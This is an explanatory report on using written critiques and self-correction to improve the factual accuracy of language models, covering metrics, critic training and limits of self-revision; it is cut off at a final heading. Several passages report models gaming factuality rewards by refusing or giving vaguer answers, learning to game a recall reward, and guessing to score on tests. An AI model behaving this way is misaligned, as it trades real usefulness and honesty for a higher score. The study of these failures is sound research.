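# Natural-language feedback and the factuality of language models: self-correction and externally grounded critique

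## What factuality, critique and grounding mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. The text is fluent and mostly sensible, but it includes some false statements, called hallucinations, that read just like the true ones. One way to deal with hallucinations is natural-language feedback, in which a critic reads the answer and writes a critique explaining in ordinary words what is wrong and why. The critic may be the same model, another model, or a model that has looked up the relevant facts. The critique can guide a revision of that answer or help train the model to make fewer such mistakes.

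An answer can be wrong about the world or about a text. Factuality means that its claims agree with the world. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) give an example of a factual error in *FActScore*. PerplexityAI, an assistant with a search engine, wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023. Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020, and the study came out before the date in the answer.

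Factual consistency is agreement with a given source document, whether or not the document is right. Suppose a newspaper article puts a town's population at 40,000 and a model's summary of the article has 60,000. The summary is inconsistent, even if 60,000 happens to be the true figure. A summary that repeated the 40,000 would be consistent and false. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, call false claims about the world "extrinsic" hallucinations and departures from a supplied text "intrinsic" ones. (The "intrinsic" in "intrinsic self-correction" is unrelated: it means that a model revises its answer with no outside information.)

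In practice the two notions are hard to separate, because nobody can check a claim against the world directly. Min and colleagues explicitly count a claim as good if a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia, supports it. So a true claim can fail because the source does not mention it. They examined 30 of the unsupported claims made by PerplexityAI, including one that an actor had donated money to charities. His Wikipedia page does not mention donations, which is weak evidence that he made none.

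### Scoring a long answer

A biography of a few paragraphs is rarely true or false as a whole. Min and colleagues found 4.4 pieces of information in the average sentence by ChatGPT, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every one separately. The score is the factual precision of the answer:

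$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all checkable claims}}$$

Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. On biographies of 183 people, human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI at 71.5%. The labelling cost about $4 per biography. For larger tests, a language model did the splitting and checking, using text retrieved from Wikipedia, and its estimated averages were within two percentage points of the human ones.

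Precision does not measure everything that critiques are supposed to improve. The table shows what a revision might do to a biography with ten claims, seven of them correct. The last column combines precision with recall, the share of a full answer's content that the biography includes. In this example, a full answer has ten correct claims.

| Version of the biography | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Precision and recall combined (F1) |
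|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Three false claims put right | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Three false claims deleted | 7 | 7 | 100% | 82% |
| Only the two safest claims kept | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

Three very different revisions have perfect precision, but the one that keeps two claims gives the reader less information than the faulty original did. The harmonic mean of precision and recall distinguishes them. *FactAlign* (2024) uses it as its main measure, with a target of 100 correct claims instead of ten, though any such target is a convention. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines recall as coverage of all the relevant, correct facts that a good answer should ideally contain, and treats that set as hidden because nobody has the full list for an open question.

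Refusals also distort the average. Min and colleagues leave out the questions that a model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14%. Its precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. On a test split evenly between these two groups, it would average 48%. A model that gave the same answers about the famous group but refused every question about the obscure group would score 80%.

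This problem also arises in training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, giving it full reward only when every claim in an answer had support. On the biography test, its precision rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. That works out to about 4.8 correct claims per answer before training and 2.7 after, so the model made far fewer false claims but also gave less true information. A variant in which the model also summarised its reasoning for the grader reached 75.7% precision with 8.0 claims per answer, or about 6.1 correct claims, so it made fewer false claims and more correct ones than the model did before training. The trained models refused roughly 30% of the questions. The share of answers with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but the study counts refusals among these, so they probably account for most of the rise.

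Precision and the number of correct claims can mislead even when used together, because neither measures whether the claims answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding coverage alone also fails. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models learned to game a recall-based reward, and also requires each part of a response to be both correct and necessary.

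### How often current models guess

With short questions the trade-off is easier to see, and there are recent figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall by a firm that evaluates AI models; the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts it at 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" has a particular definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

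The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it does not know.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October 2026 at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

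The low rates also apply only to the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, ten points more than Argon, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and means that it answered about 5% of all questions wrong. The same calculation gives about 2% for Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Together with its 50% rate, this implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Whether that is better than Carbon's result depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it.

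Language models guess partly because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that they could learn from other text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes much of the rest of their guessing to grading. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. On one such test, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy alone places o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

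### Generator, critic and reviser

A critique is an attempt to catch such errors after the model has made them. In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues describe three parties, which they compare to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. This report calls them the generator, the critic and the reviser. The generator turns a question *x* into an answer *y*. The critic takes *x* and *y* and produces a critique *c*. The reviser takes *x*, *y* and *c* and writes a new answer, which can go back to the critic for another round. One model can fill all three roles, as in Self-Refine, where a model criticises and rewrites its own output. Some critics return only a number, which is easy to use in training. Unlike written feedback, though, a number cannot identify a wrong date or propose the right one.

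The survey divides automated feedback into self-feedback and external feedback, and counts other models, tools, knowledge sources and evaluation metrics all as external. This category is too broad for factuality because it includes both a second language model that has looked nothing up and a page from an encyclopedia, and only the page adds something that people can check. The survey defines its critic as a function of the question and the answer, *C(x, y)*, which leaves out evidence. If we add evidence *E*, as in *C(x, y, E)*, we can ask separately whether a critic is the same model as the generator and whether it can see evidence that the generator lacked.

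| | No new evidence | Evidence the generator lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the generator | Self-critique, as in Self-Refine | The generator checks its answer with a search engine or a new document |
| Different model | A second model judges from memory | A second model checks the answer with a search engine or a new document |

The word "external" is ambiguous when a second model criticises an answer without consulting any outside source, and when a model uses outside sources to criticise its own answer. In the first case, the second model was trained differently, so it may well supply a fact that the generator lacks. But its objection still comes from what it learned in training, which can be wrong, and two models trained on much the same text can share an error. A method called CRITIC is an example of the second case. The model that wrote the answer queries tools such as a search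 engine before criticising it. This is self-critique in one sense, but it can turn up a fact that the model never learned.

A critic that has a document belongs in the right-hand column only if the generator did not have that document, and often the generator did. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from summaries that a model wrote with access to the source text. A detector compares each sentence of the summary with that text, a critic explains any error and suggests a fix, and a reviser makes the edits. None of these steps adds new evidence. The critique is still grounded because it rests on a text outside the model. For factual consistency, that text is the whole standard of correctness, so a careful second reading can in principle find every error. If the generator had written about the same subject from memory, rereading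 the answer could not supply a missing fact.

### Revising an answer and training a model

The easiest way to use a critique is to revise one answer. This leaves the model unchanged, so the next person who asks the same question may get the same mistake. A critique can also be used to train the model, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Its first answers may then be better even without a critic. Training takes more work up front, and people who can only use a model through its developer's service can't do it.

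Three kinds of training matter for factuality, and Chen and colleagues tried all of them on one model. Their training signal came from an automatic claim checker instead of written critiques, but the same training methods can be used with written critiques.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. The team had the model write ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest factual precision, and trained the model to reproduce it. The model can instead imitate an answer revised in response to a critique.

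Training on preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, shifts the model towards the better answers. Chen and colleagues took ten answers to a question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision. They considered only pairs of similar length, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and a model trained on unmatched pairs learns to write shorter answers. An answer and its revision can also form a preference pair, but if the reviser mostly deletes text, the model may also learn to write shorter answers.

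In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader therefore has to be fast. The original claim checker took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Their reward was the sum of precision, the number of correct claims (with diminishing returns), and a bonus if a language model judged the answer better than one from the model before this training. The bonus was meant to prevent replies like the one about Leon Wildes. Across six sets of questions, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct statements.

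## What a useful critique contains and how a critic is trained

Errors in a summary are the easiest kind to criticise, because a critic can check the summary against the source document. In one example, a model summarised a news article about the BBC's denial that it had faked a wildlife scene with an iguana and snakes. The model wrote that the scene came from the series *Planet Earth II*, a name that does not appear in the article.

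A critic has up to four jobs: to detect that the sentence contains an error, locate the words at fault ("Planet Earth II"), explain the problem (the article does not name the series) and propose a fix (remove the name).

### Detect, Critique, Refine

Detect, Critique, Refine (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a detector, a critic and a reviser. The detector is MiniCheck, a small model built to check a sentence against a document. If every sentence passes, the summary stays as it is. For each sentence that fails, the critic locates the error, explains it and proposes a fix. The reviser receives all the critiques together, so that its edits fit with one another, and is told to change as little as possible.

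The team ran the method with GPT-4 as critic and reviser, and also with small open models from Meta, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained the small models to imitate GPT-4's critiques and revisions. For comparison, they also ran the method without the detector, the critique, or both.

The results cover 267 short summaries of interviews, 57% of which were correct before revision. AlignScore is a small model that rates from 0 to 1 how well two texts agree, and the table gives the change in that rating after revision. GPT-4 also graded each version for consistency from 1 to 5 and scored the two versions side by side, which gives the share of summaries where the revision was better or worse.

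| Critic and reviser | Method | AlignScore change | GPT-4 grade change | Revision better | Revision worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained | Rewrite only | +0.05 | +0.20 | 11% | 1% |
| Llama 3, trained | Critique and revise, no detector | +0.01 | +0.04 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, trained | Detect and rewrite, no critique | +0.05 | +0.19 | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3, trained | Detect, critique, refine | +0.08 | +0.33 | 17% | 1% |
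| GPT-4 | Rewrite only | +0.03 | +0.22 | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Critique and revise, no detector | +0.10 | +0.49 | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | Detect and rewrite, no critique | +0.11 | +0.47 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Detect, critique, refine | +0.10 | +0.53 | 21% | 2% |

Only about 43% of the summaries had anything to fix, so even a method that fixed all of those could not have scored much above 43% in the "better" column.

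For Llama 3, the full method was clearly the best. The version without a detector had almost no effect, partly because its critic, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong sentences, learned to answer "no error" nearly every time. It missed 99% of the errors that human annotators had described. The version with a detector but no critique is a fairer comparison. Adding the written critique to that version raised the share of better revisions from 9% to 17%.

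The detector made little difference with GPT-4, although it lowered the share of annotator-described errors that GPT-4's critiques matched from 76% to 61%. The share fell because the detector, MiniCheck, passed some faulty sentences, which GPT-4 then never critiqued. These figures leave out false alarms, which a detector may well reduce. A detector therefore helps a critic that cannot identify faulty sentences on its own, but it limits what a better critic can find.

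The side-by-side comparison gave a similar result for longer summaries, of about 230 words. Llama 3's revisions were better 14% of the time with the full method and never without the detector, while GPT-4's were better 18% and 21% of the time, respectively. But in the separate grading by GPT-4, Llama 3's grades rose by only 0.04 with the full method, less than the 0.08 from a plain rewrite.

The content of the critique mattered too. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a second Llama 3 critic that only located errors, and had an ordinary Llama 3 revise the text using its output. The GPT-4 grade on the interview summaries rose by 0.19, compared with 0.39 when the critique also included an explanation and a fix. They also tested SelFee, an existing critic that comments on a text's overall quality. With its larger version, 31% of the revisions were worse than the original and only 12% were better.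 Existing critics such as SelFee tended to ask for missing details, even when prompted about factual consistency.

### Explanations and instructions

Unlike that experiment, an earlier one separates the explanation from the fix. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to check 2,561 machine-written news summaries, including the one about the iguana. The workers found errors in 71% of them. For each summary with errors, they wrote an explanation of what was wrong, an instruction for correcting it, and a corrected summary. The resulting collection is called DeFacto.

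The team then trained T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, to produce the corrected summary from different combinations of this material. They used DAE, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1, to score consistency, and counted how many words each output shared with the human correction.

| What the editing model received | Consistency (DAE) | Word overlap with the human correction |
|---|---|---|
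| Nothing (original summary) | 0.704 | 76.0 |
| Document and summary | 0.835 | 77.0 |
| Document, summary and explanation | 0.899 | 81.8 |
| Document, summary and instruction | 0.904 | 88.7 |
| Document, summary, explanation and instruction | 0.911 | 89.2 |
| Summary and instruction, no document | 0.857 | 87.5 |
| Human correction, for comparison | 0.905 | 100 |

Explanations or instructions alone brought the model close to the human level of consistency, and providing both added little. With two smaller editing models, explanations did as well as instructions or slightly better on consistency. Instructions had a clear advantage only in word overlap. This makes sense, because an explanation that the article never names the series leaves the editor free to delete the name, replace it or rewrite the sentence, and any of these edits can make the summary consistent.

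People wrote those critiques, though. When T0pp was trained to write the instructions instead, consistency rose only to 0.859, about a third of the improvement that human instructions gave. People rated 100 of its instructions and found 39% useful and another 31% partly useful. Every summary in this test contained an error, which made the critic's task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, when asked for instructions on the same summaries, GPT-3.5 replied that no edits were needed 24% of the time.

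### Finding every error

The human critiques in DeFacto were incomplete. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rebuilt part of the dataset into FINAL, a test in which a model must list and describe every error in a summary. They could use only a quarter of the old explanations unchanged, because many were vague or combined several errors. They then had a language model suggest errors that the crowdworkers had missed and checked each suggestion by hand, which raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as consistent, 128 contained errors, so a critic that found one of those errors would have appeared to be inventing it when judged against the old labels.

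Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four large 2024 models tested. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models probably do better.

When the models first had to decide whether a summary contained any error, and listed errors only if they answered yes, they found 42% of the errors on average, down from 57%. Their objections were more often right, but the combined score still fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Having the models list errors, and counting a summary as faulty if they listed any, also gave better yes-or-no verdicts than asking directly. Like the GPT-4 results above, this suggests that a capable critic does best when it looks for specific errors.

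The most common misses were true statements that the source did not support. The iguana error is an example, since the scene really was in *Planet Earth II*. To find out why models miss such errors, annotators took undetected cases and replaced the true detail with a similar false one, such as another British city for London. Detection rose from zero to 88%. The models had apparently been checking the claims against their background knowledge instead of the document. Better general knowledge might not fix this, because a model with more of it could accept more true statements that the document doesn't support. These misses do little harm to a reader who wants the truth, but they could badly mislead someone who needs to know what a contract or a medical record contains.

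Many false alarms occurred because a model failed to recognize that a statement followed from the text, or because it criticized the summary for omitting something when the prompt covered only what the summary contained. Others concerned information that was in neither the document nor the summary.

### Learning from human critiques

The easiest way to get a critic is to prompt a general model, but developers can also train one, as OpenAI did early on. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and judgements of summaries. They trained each model to imitate all three kinds of data, so that the same model could write a summary, detect whether it had flaws, critique it, judge critiques and revise the summary.

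In one experiment, reviewers who saw eight machine-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. They did not seem to be accepting bad objections just because a model had suggested them, since the share of the reviewers' own critiques that were valid was about the same with help (71%) and without it (73%). However, most of the extra critiques concerned content that a summary had left out, and critiques about accuracy increased only modestly.

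The team also compared how well a model could detect flaws with how well it could describe them. They measured detection by the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer had flaws, and critique by whether the model could point out a flaw that a person would accept. Models were better at detection, and the team saw no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap. But scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

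Saunders and colleagues take the gap to mean that models have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on critiques to supervise a model, since the model could recognise a bad answer and still not explain what is wrong with it. A less worrying possibility is that a model may give an answer a low score merely because it resembles bad ones, in which case there is no particular flaw to describe.

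Critiques also helped the larger models revise their own summaries, provided that the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated highest. The small models gained little or nothing. But generating several rewrites without a critique and picking the best seemed to work even better for the same amount of computing power. Any claim that a critique improved an answer needs a comparison with rewriting without one, because a second attempt can help by itself.

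### Errors found and errors invented

A critic that imitates people has trouble finding what people miss. OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from ratings instead. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained this model of the GPT-4 family to criticise computer code. People who rate critiques of code or of factual claims may not know if an obscure objection is right or what the critique has missed, and the training method had to deal with this problem.

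To train CriticGPT, its developers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and its scores served as the reward for training the critic by reinforcement learning. Without the planted bugs, raters agreed with one another less and the resulting critic was much worse.

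CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT both found far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each task. Planted bugs differ somewhat from the ones models make themselves, but on natural bugs raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The weakness was invented bugs. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but considerably more than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and also contained more false or trivial complaints. The team made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

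$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for training a model, because testing each one would take a separate, expensive training run. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting. They often deleted comments, and their final critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's but included fewer invented ones.

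A made-up example shows why the best setting depends on the generator. Suppose a critic catches 80% of false claims and wrongly objects to 10% of true ones. Suppose also that the reviser acts on every objection, correcting each false claim the critic catches but introducing an error into each true claim it objects to.

| False claims per 100 before revision | Caught and fixed | True claims ruined | False claims after revision |
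|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The same critic cuts the first generator's errors by more than half but makes the second generator slightly worse. As generators improve, critics have to raise fewer false alarms to remain useful. One way to address this is to check each objection before acting on it, as in RLAC, a 2025 training method in which a validator tests the errors a critic proposes.

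CriticGPT also found faults outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

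### Rewarding judgement as well as advice

Human ratings are expensive, but a critic can also be trained by having a reviser act on its critique and rewarding the critic if the answer improves. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline*, tried this on DeFacto with a small critic model of 700 million parameters and ChatGPT as the reviser. The reward was how much closer the edit brought the summary to a reference version. After the critic had learned to imitate human instructions, the revised summaries scored 0.772 on DAE. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.803, although the instructions became slightly less similar to the human ones. ChatGPT as critic reached 0.834 without any training, but its instructions led to much heavier rewriting.

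*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in rewarding a critic only for the revised answer. The experiments used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and trained the critic with different rewards while keeping the reviser fixed. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious. It seldom caused the reviser to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it did not get much better at correcting wrong answers. When correcting a wrong answer earned a full point and keeping a right one earned only 0.2, the critic became too aggressive. It helped the reviser correct more wrong answers, but still led it to abandon right ones.

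In both cases, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other, so it had not learned to tell them apart. The revision reward does not directly teach this skill, because a reviser can ignore a bad verdict or reach the right answer by chance.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. Let *R(y)* be 1 if an answer *y* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v* be the critic's verdict on the original answer, also 1 or 0. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict:

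$$r_{\text{verdict}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = R(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the second stage, the quality of the revised answer *y′* counts as well:

$$r = R(y') + 0.2 \, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model also helps preserve its judgement. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used as generator, critic and reviser, with the critic trained separately. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of final answers that were correct on three problem sets.

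| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | n/a |
| Imitates sample critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Rewarded for the revision only (CTRL) | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The critic trained only by imitation made the generator worse on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems. Critique-RL did best on all three problem sets, though its lead on AQuA was under one point. The separate stages may matter less than the verdict reward. With a smaller model on MATH, accuracy was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without the first stage, and 47.3% when the second stage dropped both the verdict reward and the penalty. Gains were also smaller with a stronger generator. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 80.3%.

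This is harder to apply to factuality because most long answers have no answer key. Xi and colleagues tried it on news summaries, replacing the key with a reward model's score and training the critic to predict that score. The critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries scored higher than those revised with an untrained critic. But the reward model measures general quality, and it supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the summaries may have become more pleasing without becoming more accurate.

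### Training a critic for a particular reviser

Another problem with rewarding the revision is that a good reviser may improve an answer while ignoring the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TAIScore, a reward produced by a language model that reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The model assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

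On a writing test scored out of 100, critiques from an 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way raised the reviser's score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for critiques from a 120-billion-parameter model without this training. Many older studies don't measure how much revision helps without a relevant critique. In this test, revising with no critique gained 1.0 point, and revising with a critique of some other text gained 0.6, so about a third of the trained critic's apparent benefit would have come from a second attempt alone.

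None of this directly rewards factual accuracy, and in tests on research reports it improved coverage but left most contradictions in place. Kim and colleagues trained the generator on the revisions, then checked its reports against lists of key points. The share of key points that the reports supported rose from 71.9% to 75.2% with a fixed critic, and to 76.1% when the critic and generator took turns training. The share that they contradicted was already low, at 1.15%. It was 1.09% after training with the fixed critic, a difference within the variation between runs, and 1.03% when the two took turns.

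## Self-critique without new evidence

The cheapest critic is the generator itself, because it needs no training and no documents, only another prompt. The best-known method of this kind is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model criticises and rewrites its answer in a loop, until it has no more objections or reaches a set number of rounds. If *M* is the model and *yₜ* is the answer after *t* rounds, each round has two steps:

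$$c_t = M(x, y_t) \qquad\qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_t, c_t)$$

The prompt tells the model what to do at each step, but no new information about the question enters the loop.

The idea comes from the way people edit, as when someone rereads a hurried, curt email and makes it politer. Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on dialogue, maths, coding and writing passages that had to include given words. None of these tasks tested factual recall, which is a different problem because a reader can notice a curt tone from the email alone but has to know the right date of birth to spot a wrong one.

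### Revising with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why self-correction had done so well on reasoning tests. In two earlier studies, a program had compared each answer with the answer key, and the model revised only the wrong ones, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues first ran the self-correction loop with the answer key. They then ran it without the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Two of their tests are fairly close to factual recall. CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that combine several facts, which the models answered from memory. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

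| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The gains with the answer key are at most slightly larger than guessing would produce. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so four remain after a wrong answer. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among those four each time the key showed that it was wrong, two guesses would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 gained less than it would have by guessing, probably because it tended to stick to its first answer.

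GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply without the answer key partly because the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are also fairly plausible, so a model that looks for an alternative will find one. But the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 were told to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. After one round, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.0% to 81.5% on CommonSenseQA, and Llama 2 fell from 64.0% to 37.5%.

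*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion and argues that self-correction works if the prompts are fair and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is zero. But accuracy fell in the runs with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, which seem to meet both conditions.

The samples were small, though. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models answered only 200 CommonSenseQA questions, so GPT-4's losses there amount to about five questions. HotpotQA had 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop from 49% to 43% is a net loss of six. The drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on CommonSenseQA are far too large to be noise, but the evidence on answering from memory is weak.

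### Weak first answers

Self-correction can also look effective because the initial prompt was unclear and produced a poor first answer. In Self-Refine's word-list task, the model had to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the initial prompt did not clearly state this requirement. In the critique step, the model then had to identify the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran this with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the initial prompt asking for a paragraph that included all of the concepts, coverage was 81.8% on the first attempt, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

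Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found two common faults in research published up to May 2024. Some studies used answer keys, and others started from weak prompts. In some Self-Refine prompts, for example, the worked examples for the first answer had wrong labels. The survey's standard for a fair test was that self-correction must improve on the best first answer the model could have given with the same information. By that standard, no major study had shown that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers was enough to improve them in general tasks.

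The same standard applies to outside help. A system that uses a search engine only to check its answer may improve on its first attempt, but it could also have searched before answering. Comparing the two attempts therefore shows that search helps, but not whether the critique adds anything.

Kamoi and colleagues were more positive about self-correction in three other cases. It works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. It also works after large-scale training on feedback, typically with more than 100,000 examples. And it can work with prompting alone when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can take each name and ask where that person was born. Chain-of-Verification does this, asking each question in a separate context. Across the studies, models could usually revise well once they had good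 feedback, but had difficulty producing that feedback themselves.

### The break-even condition

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each there are. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. After revision, the right answers consist of those that were right and stayed right, *a*(1 − *h*), and those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *a*)*r*. Subtracting the initial accuracy gives the change:

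$$\Delta = a(1-h) + (1-a)r - a = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*, or equivalently:

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the first answer is right, and it grows quickly as models improve.

| Accuracy of first answers | How many times higher than the harm rate the recovery rate must be | Highest harm rate that a 35% recovery rate can offset |
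|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 35% |
| 80% | 4 | 8.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.35% |

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 2,762 | 159 |
| Wrong before | 122 | 227 |

The model started with 2,921 right answers, or 89.3%. It repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and spoiled 159 of the 2,921 right ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. The change is

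$$0.107 \times 0.350 - 0.893 \times 0.054 \approx -0.011$$

or a loss of 1.1 percentage points. A wrong answer was more than six times as likely to change for the better as a right answer was to change for the worse, but at this accuracy the ratio had to be 8.4. With the same two rates, revision would have helped any model that started below about 86.5%. The loss is small, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.1 points.

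The formula also gives a minimum for the share of right answers that GPT-3.5 lost on CommonSenseQA. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round, so that round must have made about half of the right answers wrong, and more if it corrected any wrong ones.

The rates are not fixed for a given method. A stronger model's remaining errors may be the ones it is worst at noticing, which would lower the recovery rate just as the break-even point rises. The formula also assumes that every question has an answer both before and after revision. This isn't true of the claims in a biography, because the reviser can delete claims or add new ones.

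### Twenty-nine open models

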